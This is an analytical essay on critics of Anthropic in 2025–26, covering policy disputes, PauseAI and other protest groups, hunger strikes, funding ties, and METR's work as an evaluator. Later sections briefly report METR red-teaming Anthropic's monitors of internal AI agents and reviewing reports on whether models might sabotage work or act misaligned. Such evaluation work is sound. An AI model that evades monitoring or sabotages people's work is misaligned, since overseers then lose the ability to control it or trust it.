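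Anyone can check those criticisms against the text, but the critics also inferred a motive. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it feared the government being unable to enforce rules against everyone. The journalist Kelsey Piper thought the company was terrified of giving the executive branch a power to stop it at short notice. Anthropic has some reason to fear this, because American export controls stopped access to two of its models on 12 June, and the company restored it only on 1 July. Bullock accepted that someone who takes safety seriously might limit emergency powers that a hostile president could abuse. That explains the high bar for suspending a model, but not the override of state laws.

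Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft's details. He said the damage thresholds came straight from California law, and that some members of Congress would not vote for a bill that left the states unconstrained. He argued that a court should be able to act quickly, as it can now over dangerous workplaces and chemicals. Mowshowitz rejected the comparison because a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo. He wanted the government to be able to take a model down and argue about it afterwards. He granted that letting a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally was one big improvement on earlier proposals.

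Amodei's principles of 30 November are closer to what the critics wanted. They would make federal law a minimum that states could exceed in many areas, keep companies liable for carelessness even if they had followed the rules, and let authorities block training and internal use as well as release. The criticism may have changed his mind, or the draft may have been an opening offer, as Cimino's account suggests. Principles commit Anthropic to less than a bill does, so its next draft will be better evidence of what it wants.

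### Samin's dossier

Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner, has tried to show that such episodes form a pattern. He argues in a long dossier that nobody should trust Anthropic's leaders unless the company changes how it is governed. Some of the dossier concerns the alleged promise not to push the frontier of AI capabilities, and much of the rest is about candour.

Samin's clearest example is New York's RAISE Act, which Bores sponsored. In June 2025 Jack Clark wrote publicly that the bill might endanger smaller companies by imposing fines of millions of dollars for minor technical violations. The bill applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on training frontier models. Clark's statement was misleading, and Samin thinks he misled people deliberately. Clark may instead have carelessly misread a bill that was still changing, although he ran Anthropic's policy work and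 had less excuse than most.

Samin also objects to the company seeking money from Gulf states. Amodei had told staff that he disliked enriching dictators but found it hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit. His explanation seems more candid than most of what the dossier covers, and it is another example of the company setting aside a preference because of the cost of staying at the frontier.

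On governance, Samin criticizes the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Nobody has shown that shareholders have used this provision or threatened to use it. Whether the trust could resist shareholders in a dispute about a profitable model is a matter of judgement.

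The dossier ends with questions for employees, which *What could be more topical on the EAF* reproduces. One is why Anthropic is "consistently against" regulation that would slow everyone down. "Consistently" was already too strong when Anthropic was supporting SB 53, and Amodei has since asked for a legal speed limit. Another is whether Clark acts on his own or with the other leaders' agreement. The most pointed is whether Anthropic's leaders would keep their promises to employees if doing so meant falling behind in the race.

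One forum user disliked how Samin had arranged his material but still thought it was important. The user supposed that Anthropic had explained most of these incidents to its staff. If so, employees may have good reasons, unknown to outsiders, to trust their leaders, but they heard those reasons from the leaders whose honesty is in question.

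## PauseAI and the street protests against Anthropic

Critics have held two hunger strikes and at least three marches outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters since September 2025. The organisers were mostly a few individuals and a group called Stop the AI Race, which is newer than PauseAI. PauseAI, the best-known group campaigning for a pause, doesn't seem to have organised any of the protests, though many people associate them with it and some of its members joined in.

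### Groups that are easy to confuse

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. Its name was inspired by the open letter published that March by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which is now the group's largest single funder. Fortune (2026) reports that the group's first protest was outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, but the first protest listed on PauseAI's website took place four days earlier, at Google DeepMind in London. PauseAI says it has built a presence in more than 15 countries on $600,000 in total. In 2026 it warned supporters that its funds would run out in October.

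PauseAI US is a separate organisation from the international PauseAI group. Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and used to work on wild animal welfare, leads it from Berkeley. It concentrates on lawmakers, and reports 194 meetings with them and over 5,000 calls and emails from supporters. When the international group asked the AI risk community for money in 2026, its appeal covered PauseAI US in a single line. A reader objected that nobody could judge the international group without understanding the American one, and a staff member promised a fuller account later.

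According to *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026), Guido Reichstadter, a veteran of climate protests, and Sam Kirchner met through PauseAI and both favoured civil resistance, which PauseAI does not allow. They founded Stop AI to practise it. Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI safety researcher, organises Stop the AI Race.

| Group | Demand | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | A treaty that pauses the training of the most powerful general-purpose AI | Lawful protest, lobbying by volunteers |
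| PauseAI US | A pause on frontier development until it is safe | Lobbying American lawmakers, petitions, public events |
| Stop AI | A permanent ban on AGI and the closure of companies building it | Civil disobedience |
| Stop the AI Race | A promise from each lab to pause if all the others do | Marches with other groups |

Little of PauseAI's own campaigning has concerned Anthropic. Its list of protests up to early 2024 names OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. In March 2026, PauseAI's website also listed a three-day picket near OpenAI, a protest about the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML and a campaign over Google DeepMind's "broken promises", but still nothing at Anthropic. PauseAI US may have held small events that are on neither list.

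The group came closest to a street protest against Anthropic with a march in London on 28 February 2026, which PauseAI UK organised with Pull the Plug and others. The marchers wanted the head of every leading AI company, including Amodei, to support a pause publicly, but they walked from OpenAI's office to those of Google and Meta. PauseAI (2026) put the turnout at more than 300 in its press release, while another page of its website gives a figure of around 500. Either figure would be a large increase for PauseAI UK, whose biggest protest a year or so earlier had drawn fewer than 50 people.

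### What PauseAI wants to pause

In its formal proposal, PauseAI (2024) asks for a stop to the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. A system would count as more powerful if it met any of three conditions:

- it has more than 10¹² parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model
- its training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations
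- its developers expect it to be more capable than GPT-4

PauseAI proposes a treaty, signed by all members of the United Nations, that would set up an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The new agency would have to approve the release of new models and any training run above a certain size. It would look for secret runs by tracking chips, inspecting data centres and rewarding whistleblowers. Like MIRI, PauseAI would exempt specialised systems.

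Models better than GPT-4 already existed when PauseAI issued this version in October 2024, so the proposal's comparison with GPT-4 makes it amount to a ban on training any new frontier model. PauseAI suggests a much lower threshold for requiring permission, one billion parameters, which is fewer than GPT-2 had in 2019. Universities and small companies train models of that size, and an agency that had to approve all of them would have little time left for the dangerous ones.

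Like MIRI's halt, PauseAI's pause has no end date. PauseAI accepts that alignment may be unsolvable, in which case it thinks nobody should ever train such systems. It also thinks no single company or country should control a superintelligence, even a safe one, so Anthropic could solve alignment completely and still not meet its conditions.

### How protest is supposed to bring a pause about

PauseAI doesn't expect any company to pause alone, because it would lose too much money, and doesn't expect any country to either. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* describes two routes to an international pause. One is a treaty, like those that banned blinding laser weapons and ozone-damaging chemicals. The other is through the supply chain, which explains the protest about ASML. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips used to train AI, TSMC makes them, and ASML builds the machines TSMC needs, so if any of the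 three stopped, the whole industry would have to stop too.

Either route requires persuading politicians, and PauseAI thinks it can contribute by showing them that voters care. Even if a policy expert convinces a member of parliament that the danger is real, the member may do nothing, because acting would mean fighting a rich industry over an issue no constituent has mentioned. PauseAI says that at a conference in the European Parliament in February 2026, a member, Saskia Bricmont, agreed with its position but asked for more public support. Protests are meant to make that support visible. They also recruit volunteers, who write to and visit politicians, and even small protests can attract reporters because the subject is new.

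PauseAI expects the decisive moment to come after a shocking event, when many people suddenly want to act. It argues that a movement can use such a moment only if it has built its organisation beforehand.

The summer of 2026 was a partial test of PauseAI's theory. Public concern grew after the attack on Hugging Face, but much of it centred on Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and politicians' warnings, and the September march was smaller than the one in March. That doesn't refute the theory, since the organisers gave only two days' notice and held the march on a working morning. PauseAI would probably answer that it needed more money and time. Still, nobody has yet shown that the movement can use a frightening event to draw a crowd.

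### From one hunger strike to a series of marches

On 1 September 2025 Reichstadter, then 45, set up a folding chair near an entrance to Anthropic's headquarters, with a chalkboard announcing a hunger strike. He had fasted for two weeks in 2022 over climate change. This time he delivered a letter asking Amodei to stop developing frontier AI, and called on managers and employees to repair the harm they had already done. Within two weeks, The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025) described him as one of several people worldwide on hunger strike against AI.

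Trazzi, one of the others, fasted outside Google DeepMind's London headquarters. He asked for less than Reichstadter did: a public statement from Demis Hassabis that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if all the other major companies agreed to do the same. Trazzi had already stopped by the time Reichstadter ended his fast after 30 days on vitamins and electrolytes. Morgan reports that neither company responded.

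Reichstadter's demand had no effect, but Trazzi's became the basis of a campaign. On 21 March 2026, less than four weeks after Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause, Stop the AI Race marched from Anthropic's office to those of OpenAI and xAI. In *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, Trazzi (2026) had described the march as a reaction to that change and expected about 140 people, but nearly 200 came. Nate Soares of MIRI was among the speakers, and participants included people from PauseAI and from QuitGPT, which urges people to give up AI tools.

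Futurism reported that the protesters wanted a complete stop to AI development, but omitted the condition that every other major lab stop too. Dada (2026), in *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause*, mentioned the other labs but reversed the condition, writing that companies should halt "unless" all the leading labs agreed to pause together. Dada also reported that none of the companies responded publicly.

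Three months later, Favaro and Clark came close to answering when they wrote that they expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if its leading rivals verifiably did. There is no evidence that the march prompted this. Trazzi wasn't satisfied, because they had stated an expectation rather than a commitment. On 11 July he led another march, past OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with 13 groups and an expected 200 people. By then the condition for a pause explicitly included China.

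The march of 17 September was organized in a hurry. Amodei had called for a slower pace five days earlier and Altman had agreed, but the federal government had done nothing, so Trazzi appealed to the city. According to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears*, dozens of people walked from OpenAI to Anthropic and on to City Hall, where they asked the mayor and the Board of Supervisors to declare an AI emergency. They also urged the two companies' employees to quit and push for international limits. Amodei and Altman were both in town to speak at Dreamforce, a technology conference next door to Anthropic's office.

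This demand was weaker than the March one, which did not require any lab to stop alone. Trazzi wanted the city to enforce a pause on frontier development within San Francisco. Google DeepMind could have carried on in London, and Anthropic and OpenAI could have moved their work elsewhere.

### Elliot Callender's hunger strike

People protested in several places on the day of Anthropic's stock-market debut. Four days later, on 23 November 2026, Elliot Callender, 22, began a hunger strike outside the company's headquarters. He wants Anthropic to stop recursive self-improvement, spend its money on lobbying for a treaty between two countries, and warn its users about its products. He had demonstrated against Anthropic and OpenAI earlier that year.

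He has published eight conditions, and says he will stop if any one of them is met. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) describes them all. Four concern AI:

- Anthropic puts a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products
- Anthropic halts all AI research, development and training, and puts at least 80% of its cash and revenue into lobbying for the treaty
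- governments ratify a treaty that halts such work
- California or the federal government uses its executive powers to halt recursive self-improvement in the United States

The others would let him leave without a victory. He would stop if he found a better use for his time, such as research into improving human thinking, or if someone produced a credible new theory of how agents make decisions. He would also stop if civil infrastructure collapsed for more than 72 hours, or if his health fell below limits he has set.

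A second protester, Sky Parker, joined Callender for a planned four days, and on Thanksgiving several people sat with him at a table laid with empty plates. When Davis (2026) asked Anthropic about the protest for *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*, the company did not immediately respond. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reports that Callender was on the tenth day of his hunger strike on 2 December. He has said he could continue for 40 days or more, and he plans to take his demands to OpenAI afterwards.

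The warning label is the most interesting condition because Anthropic could meet it in an afternoon. The label would explain why AI systems with very different goals might all find it useful to gather resources or avoid being switched off, state how long researchers have discussed extinction, and mention the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic had already warned investors in its prospectus that AI could end humanity, so Callender is asking it to tell customers something similar. Having warned investors, Anthropic can't easily argue that users don't need to know. It could reasonably object to mentioning the Hugging Face attack, since the agents involved belonged to OpenAI.

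### The case for protesting at the lab that claims to care

The protesters agree with Anthropic about more than they do with any of its rivals, and they see that agreement as a reason to protest there. Amodei already accepts that AI might be catastrophic, so they can go straight to arguing for a pause. PauseAI applied the same reasoning to OpenAI on an event page for the London march. Hassabis had told an interviewer he would support a pause in principle, and PauseAI wrote that the other two lab heads, having admitted the extreme risks, "should only need a bit more pressure".

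Protesters may also find agreement among lab staff. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* reports that more than 1,000 researchers at frontier labs signed a letter in 2026 warning of a "real risk" that AI could advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. Protesters outside an oil company can't count on many people inside agreeing with them. Protesters can also quote Anthropic's promises back to it, as the marchers did in March. PauseAI had used this method before, in a protest against Google DeepMind over commitments it said the company had broken.

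The last part of the argument is that if Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both promised to pause provided everyone else did, OpenAI would find it harder to say that its rivals left it no choice. But PauseAI's count of "one down, two to go" leaves out Meta, xAI and the Chinese labs, all of which would have to join before anyone was obliged to stop.

A lab that would rather everyone stopped than everyone raced loses almost nothing by promising to stop if the others do, because the promise has no effect until they have all agreed. Refusing this conditional demand is therefore some evidence that a lab would rather race. The demand impressed the writer Robin Sloan enough that he joined a march in July. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) says he wouldn't have joined a march against AI in general.

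The promise is riskier than it looks, however, because somebody would have to decide whether a rival had "credibly" stopped, and a lab that got this wrong would lose its lead to a cheat. Amodei also has a more basic reason to refuse, since he has called a pause undesirable as well as infeasible. If he means it, pressure alone shouldn't get him to sign, and a promise he signed only under pressure would be worth little. Someone would have to persuade him that a pause is good. Even then, the protests may have some value, because they make it harder for a lab to blame the race for a decision it would have made anyway.

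### Objections to the choice of target

One objection is that these protests punish candour. If protesters hold a hunger strike outside a company that admits the danger but leave alone a company that dismisses it, other executives will learn to say less. PauseAI is somewhat open to this objection because its event page gives the executives' honesty as the reason for pressing them. The objection applies less to the marches than to the hunger strikes, since marchers also went to OpenAI, Google and xAI. Protesters can also reply that Anthropic gains recruits and goodwill from its candour, so it isn't unfair to ask it to act on what it says.

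A second complaint is that Anthropic is the wrong target. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Reichstadter's strike, one commenter remarked that Anthropic wasn't even the most famous company neglecting AI safety. Protesters with other concerns have targeted OpenAI instead. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* describes a small crowd outside OpenAI in 2026 chanting against robot war and state surveillance, and the same edition reported that the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Someone who cares mostly about military AI would have had little reason to picket Anthropic that week, but this gives no reason to spare it to protesters who think any lab's superintelligence would kill everyone.

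The objection that protest loses goodwill seems stronger than either of these, at least for hunger strikes. A fast only puts pressure on a company if onlookers blame it for refusing, so the fast makes the company a villain unless the company gives in. Callender is open about this, and Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* quotes his remark that it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to go more than 40 days. Employees who might have listened to an argument may resent the pressure. A defender of the 2025 strikes asked in reply whether any protest avoids implying that its target has done something wrong. That is a fair point, but a march ends in an afternoon and doesn't make the company responsible for anyone's health.

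### How far protest should go

The community argued at length about the 2025 hunger strikes. One forum user reasoned that a hunger strike can either force a company to act or attract attention. Nobody thought it would force Anthropic to act, and the user expected the attention to come almost entirely from people who already agreed. The user also thought it might encourage others to starve themselves for attention, and so reported the post about it to the moderators. Another user thought the community was far too quick to call such protests useless.

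Events have partly supported both of them. Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge all covered the strikes, so word spread well beyond the forums. But Trazzi copied Reichstadter within days, and Callender did so a year later. Another critic wanted the community to assume that most people who decide to risk their lives for it have miscalculated, especially when others who share their values disagree about the effects. One of the strikers answered that their fasts had been short enough to be relatively safe. Callender's health limits suggest that he has thought about the problem, but someone weakened by hunger may not be the best judge of when to apply them.

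Stop AI has gone further by breaking the law. On 22 February 2025, its members padlocked a chain across the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat in front of it. They refused a police offer to let them continue on the public pavement. Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old retired teacher, argued at her trial that she had acted out of necessity to prevent a much greater harm. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the extinction statement, testified for her defence. A jury convicted her in June 2026, and she began a seven-day jail term that August. IBTimes UK believes she is the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest.

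The boundary between the groups became more important in April 2026, after an attack on Sam Altman. Fortune reported that the suspect had been active on PauseAI's Discord server and that Stop AI's earlier actions against OpenAI were under new scrutiny. PauseAI invites the public to join its server, so the suspect's presence there is weak evidence that the group encouraged him, but it still had to answer questions about the attack. This is a practical argument for its ban on direct action, because a group that asks politicians for meetings needs them to trust its methods.

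PauseAI nevertheless thinks radical activists are useful because they can make its own demands look moderate. The climate movement offers some support for this. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Cathy Rogers, a research consultant with Social Change Lab, said one of that movement's main lessons was the value of "strategic and tactical diversity", with some groups changing how the public thinks and others pressing for specific measures. This division of labour works best if the public can tell the groups apart, and people who confuse PauseAI with Stop AI may blame PauseAI for what Stop AI does.

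A broad movement also has to tolerate different aims. According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, told the London crowd that they had come with different concerns, including labour, art and democracy, and had all concluded that AI should slow down. Scott Alexander described the July marchers as about half from the AI risk community and half from groups opposed to data centres, and thought it basically had to work that way. This mix makes the crowd larger but somewhat weakens its message, because a company can satisfy a neighbour's complaint about a data centre without slowing its model training.

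Pho notices a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how willing they are to take drastic measures. Someone who believes that everyone may die has reason to do whatever makes that less likely, and a drastic act that loses public support could make it more likely. The gap therefore doesn't show that advocates doubt the danger, though an outsider might conclude that. Soares, for example, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 50%, and he contributed to the March protest by giving a speech.

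## How money, jobs and friendships affect the criticism

Someone who used to work at Anthropic, has friends on its staff or depends on a donor who owns its shares can lose more by criticising the company than the afternoon most people give up to join a march. Many connected critics have at least one of these ties. Some people trust these critics more because they have something to lose by speaking out, while others suspect that the ties keep much of the community quiet. A few conservative commentators dismiss both critics and evaluators as members of one circle.

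### The ties among donors, labs and evaluators

Anthropic's early investors Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz also pay for much of the work on AI risk. Tallinn gives partly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Moskovitz mainly through Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. For example, the *Funders* list from Epoch AI, a non-profit that measures AI progress, shows $8.5 million from Coefficient Giving in April 2025 and another $22.7 million in October 2026.

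Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, valued at about $1.5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*. At that price, a 0.1% stake is worth $1.5 billion. If Tallinn and Moskovitz spend their gains on grants, a rise in Anthropic's share price will increase funding for the groups that monitor it.

Staff shares have a similar effect. Early employees could pledge up to half their shares to charity, and Anthropic promised to add three for each one pledged. Someone with 100 shares could keep 50 and send 200 to charity. For people who joined after about mid-2024, Anthropic adds one share for each one pledged. An employee wrote on LessWrong that owning shares had hardly changed their incentives, because colleagues had pledged far more to causes the employee also supported. The employee said that without any shares, they would still have had about 99% as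 much altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed. The same reasoning applies to anyone outside the company who hopes those causes will get the money.

The family and work ties are just as close. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Paul Christiano worked with Dario Amodei at OpenAI and once shared a house with him. Christiano later led the research centre where METR began and served for a time on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. 80,000 Hours has long advised people on whether to work at the labs, so a critic who has been in the community for years probably has friends who took jobs there.

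Ordinary disclosure rules don't cover many of these ties. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, bars reporters from covering a company that employs their spouse (*Editorial standards and ethics*). It discloses romantic and financial relationships, but not friendships.

### Whether criticism is worth more when it costs something

Huamani (2026) reported in *'Gambling with our lives'* that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years. Someone who gives up a salary to say something probably believes it, so his words are better evidence of conviction than the same words from someone with no job to lose.

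His departure shows how worried he was, but it is much weaker evidence that he was right. To judge that, people outside the company needed to know what he had seen there. According to *Follow the Power*, a newsletter article hostile to the AI risk community, when WIRED asked him whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he answered "No, not yet". On that point, his inside knowledge counted in the company's favour.

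The personal losses from criticising a lab are also easy to exaggerate. A widely reported resignation gives the person who resigned an audience, and some donors pay for criticism. The same article reports that in 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $516,000 for Encode AI, where Nathan Calvin works, and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo leads. Calvin wrote the list of nine charges against Anthropic. Scrutinising AI companies is part of his job, so his criticism probably puts his income at less risk than it would an Anthropic employee's, but this has no bearing on whether the charges are accurate.

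### Whether the ties keep people quiet

Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety published the MisAnthropic Statement, which calls Anthropic unsafe, the day before the company began trading. According to a second-hand report, Hendrycks claimed that month that some safety groups, which he did not name, had privately supported the statement but been afraid to sign it.

The claim is plausible, because a small group that hopes for grants from Anthropic's investors, donations from its staff or access to its models has reasons to stay off such a list. Anthropic has also restricted criticism directly. *What could be more topical on the EAF* relays an accusation that Anthropic put secret non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and gave them up only after OpenAI faced public criticism for doing the same. But such clauses affect former employees, so they wouldn't explain why an independent group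 refused to sign.

Friendship can have a milder effect. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contains a complaint about job listings at the labs. The critic was shocked by the listings and called them "pretty damn bad", but offered to "handle this privately and not make it bigger". If many complaints begin this way, the community will look more contented to outsiders than it is.

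Another public letter gives some idea of how many people would rather not be named. akrolsmir's copy of the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), saved in July, lists 1,134 employees of AI companies, 533 of them from Anthropic. Signing was very unlikely to be seen as rebellion, since the first two names are those of the chief scientists of Thinking Machines and OpenAI. Even so, 267 people, nearly a quarter, signed anonymously. Some may value their privacy. But if that many hide their names on a letter their bosses have signed, at least some people are probably afraid to sign one attacking a company they depend on.

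Groups may have had other reasons to refuse. The statement urged readers to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power", as quoted in The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). A group could agree that Anthropic had broken promises and still find that wording unfair. It might also have disliked appearing beside those of the campaign's backers who want AI to advance faster. Telling the organiser that they supported him privately may also have been a polite way for groups to refuse.

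Hendrycks benefits from the claim of hidden support because it makes his statement look less isolated. He also has a tie to xAI, one of Anthropic's rivals. TIME's profile *Dan Hendrycks* describes how he became an adviser to Elon Musk's company in 2023 after emailing Igor Babuschkin, one of its co-founders. Babuschkin signed the statement in 2026. These interests are a good reason to ask Hendrycks for names, but not to assume that he invented the groups.

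The amount of criticism the community produces suggests that fear of speaking out is not widespread. Tallinn was one of Anthropic's main early backers, but a fund associated with him supports Calvin's employer, and he helped found the Future of Life Institute, whose leaders signed the statement. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, endorsed Coxon's warning 83 minutes after it appeared. This took less courage than it seems, because he was agreeing that AI could be catastrophic, as Anthropic itself says, and did not accuse the company of anything.

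Any suppression is therefore probably uneven. It would be strongest among groups that need something from Anthropic that they can't get elsewhere, and it would often lead critics to soften their wording or send a private email. A named group that lost a grant after criticising the company would be better evidence of suppression than even many unnamed supporters.

### Whether the ties discredit critics and evaluators

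*Follow the Power* uses the same connections to attack the critics. It takes up an argument by David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, that an existing network of campaigners had spread Coxon's warning. Calvin, Kokotajlo and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network shared the warning within 15 minutes. The article adds that Tallinn was "an early owner" of Anthropic and also funded groups that spread the warning. It concedes that no document shows him directing a post, but advises citizens to ask whether these groups are independent before asking what they think about the future.

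The timing suggests that the campaigners knew each other or were watching for such a post, but not that they serve Anthropic's interests. Five weeks later Calvin attacked the company's draft federal bill, which an ally who wanted Anthropic to write the rules would have welcomed. A critic's ties matter most when readers have to take the critic's word for something. Calvin's funding hardly matters in that dispute, because other people could read the bill he was describing.

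Readers often have to take METR's word, which makes attacks on its independence more serious. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), drawing on the New York Post, argues that METR "is not as independent as advertised". It cites Christiano's old friendship with Amodei and Karnofsky's marriage to Amodei's sister. It adds that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, was close to effective altruism as a student and that several staff members came from Oxford.

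The Oxford connection is worthless as evidence, since a university trains people of every opinion. Christiano's friendship is relevant but indirect, because METR has been a separate organisation since December 2023. The marriage does bear on METR, though The Blaze doesn't explain how. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) assessed the danger that Anthropic's models might act against people's wishes and contribute to a catastrophe, and put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible". Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, was one of the report's four authors, and METR reviewed it and agreed.

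### How METR pays for its work

METR is funded by donations and says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations from people who work at frontier labs. Its earlier rule was looser. Barnes wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR would accept money from lab employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as this made up less than half of METR's funding. The stricter rule is expensive to keep now that Anthropic's staff have so much to give away.

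METR has raised money elsewhere. In 2024 it received a grant of about $17 million through the Audacious Project, a group of donors organised by TED (METR, *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024). In August 2026 it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months.

METR still has some conflicts of interest. It uses the labs' models for free and competes with the labs for staff. Barnes wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". METR evaluates Anthropic, but some of its funding comes from donors who follow the recommendations of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is associated with an Anthropic investor. Coefficient Giving isn't among the donors METR names, but the list ends with "many others". Barnes used to own shares in OpenAI. She says that she would have sold them sooner if OpenAI had given her more chances to, and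 that in September 2021 she made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of them.

The public may not know about every tie. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy for sensitive information, including information about METR's funding and its relationships with labs. An evaluator has to keep its clients' secrets, but this can prevent outsiders from judging its conflicts of interest.

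*Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, an earlier statement from METR, said that the organisation had only tried out informal tests with Anthropic, OpenAI and others before they released models, and had no formal arrangement with any of them. METR wanted to correct the belief that it officially oversaw the labs and would raise the alarm if something was wrong. An organisation mainly interested in its own standing might have left that belief uncorrected.

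### The terms of METR's work at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Under the study's terms, Anthropic could remove any information that wasn't already public. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and reveal whether Anthropic had removed anything METR's findings depended on. These terms appear in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German version of METR's report.

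METR used that freedom to disclose how much Anthropic had removed. The disclosure was not routine, because METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a trial assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, said that, except where noted, none of the companies had removed anything important to its conclusions. These statements at least let readers tell which of METR's reports they have to take more on trust.

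In a post that ETV Bharat reproduced, Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions". That seems true of the conclusions, but METR had less control over the evidence. For its review, METR (2025) used internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees, all of which came from Anthropic. A reviewer in this position can catch a bad argument or an inconsistent answer, but will have more trouble finding out about a document that nobody mentioned.

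### What METR concluded, and how much to trust it

METR has found fault with Anthropic several times. In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found several new weaknesses. That month METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. Anthropic sent a revised report during the review, and METR published its opinion of both versions.

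METR did the same in May with the February risk report and found its claim about automated research poorly supported. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) adds that Anthropic's argument had overlooked the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. By November METR had concluded that such a speed-up was under way. METR published both reviews and an appendix on the differences, so readers can see which criticisms Anthropic addressed by changing its text.

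On 20 October 2026, METR reviewed the discussion of misalignment in high-stakes settings in Anthropic's August report. A week later, Mowshowitz summarized METR's position as questioning the report's methodology while affirming that the risk was low. These judgements are compatible, because a reviewer can find a flaw in a report's methods and still be confident in its conclusion after checking it another way. But anyone who wants to share that confidence needs to see the other check, and for an AI company it may rest on evidence that isn't public.

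A sceptic could say that METR criticised the method to look independent and then gave its friends the answer they wanted. To illustrate how much this suspicion should count, suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all risk reports are sound. A neutral reviewer approves 80% of the sound reports and 20% of the unsound ones, while a friendly reviewer approves 95% of the sound reports and 60% of the unsound ones.

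| Reviewer | Chance that an approved report is sound | Chance that a criticised report is unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80% | 80% |
| Friendly | 61% | 89% |

Approval from the friendly reviewer is weaker evidence, but it still raises the chance that the report is sound from 50% to 61%. Ignoring it completely would make sense only if the reviewer approved unsound reports as often as sound ones. Criticism from the friendly reviewer is stronger evidence than criticism from the neutral one. If METR is too close to Anthropic, people should discount its finding that the risk was low and take its objections in May more seriously.

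The Blaze also suspects the opposite bias, since it regards the community's fears as "manufactured". An evaluator that shared those fears would be inclined to exaggerate the danger, which would make its finding of low risk more credible and its estimate of the speed-up more doubtful. METR's own forecasts count against such a bias. Mowshowitz notes that its team had not expected AI to accelerate research much, and that Ryan Greenblatt, now on its staff, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's estimate was well above that range.

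METR's record is good evidence that it will publish findings Anthropic would rather not hear. But Anthropic has kept inviting METR back, so the record can't show how METR would behave if a finding threatened to end the relationship. A low risk from the models METR examined is also weak evidence about the risk from their successors. METR's ties to Anthropic are a good reason to have someone else check its work, preferably someone with no history in the community. Anthropic would first have to show that reviewer the evidence it removed from METR's report.

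## Connected critics and outside critics compared

Many people with no history in the AI risk community also criticise Anthropic. Some think it neglects the harm AI does today, some think its warnings are advertising, and others accuse it of wanting laws that would hold back its competitors. In November 2026, people from these camps signed a statement against the company alongside Nate Soares of MIRI. They could agree on the wording partly because it left out most of their disagreements.

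### What outside critics object to

Sarah Myers West is co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies. In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause, she said she took the commitment to mean that Anthropic would stop building its tools if it believed it could no longer control them. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, her colleague Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, says that from the first version of the policy onwards, Anthropic paid too much attention to possible catastrophes and too little to the harm current AI can do, such as ordinary chatbot errors. She thought Anthropic was now dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used in its marketing. Many connected critics felt they had lost a safeguard, or at least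 a promise, but Khlaaf doesn't seem to have regarded the policy as much of a safeguard.

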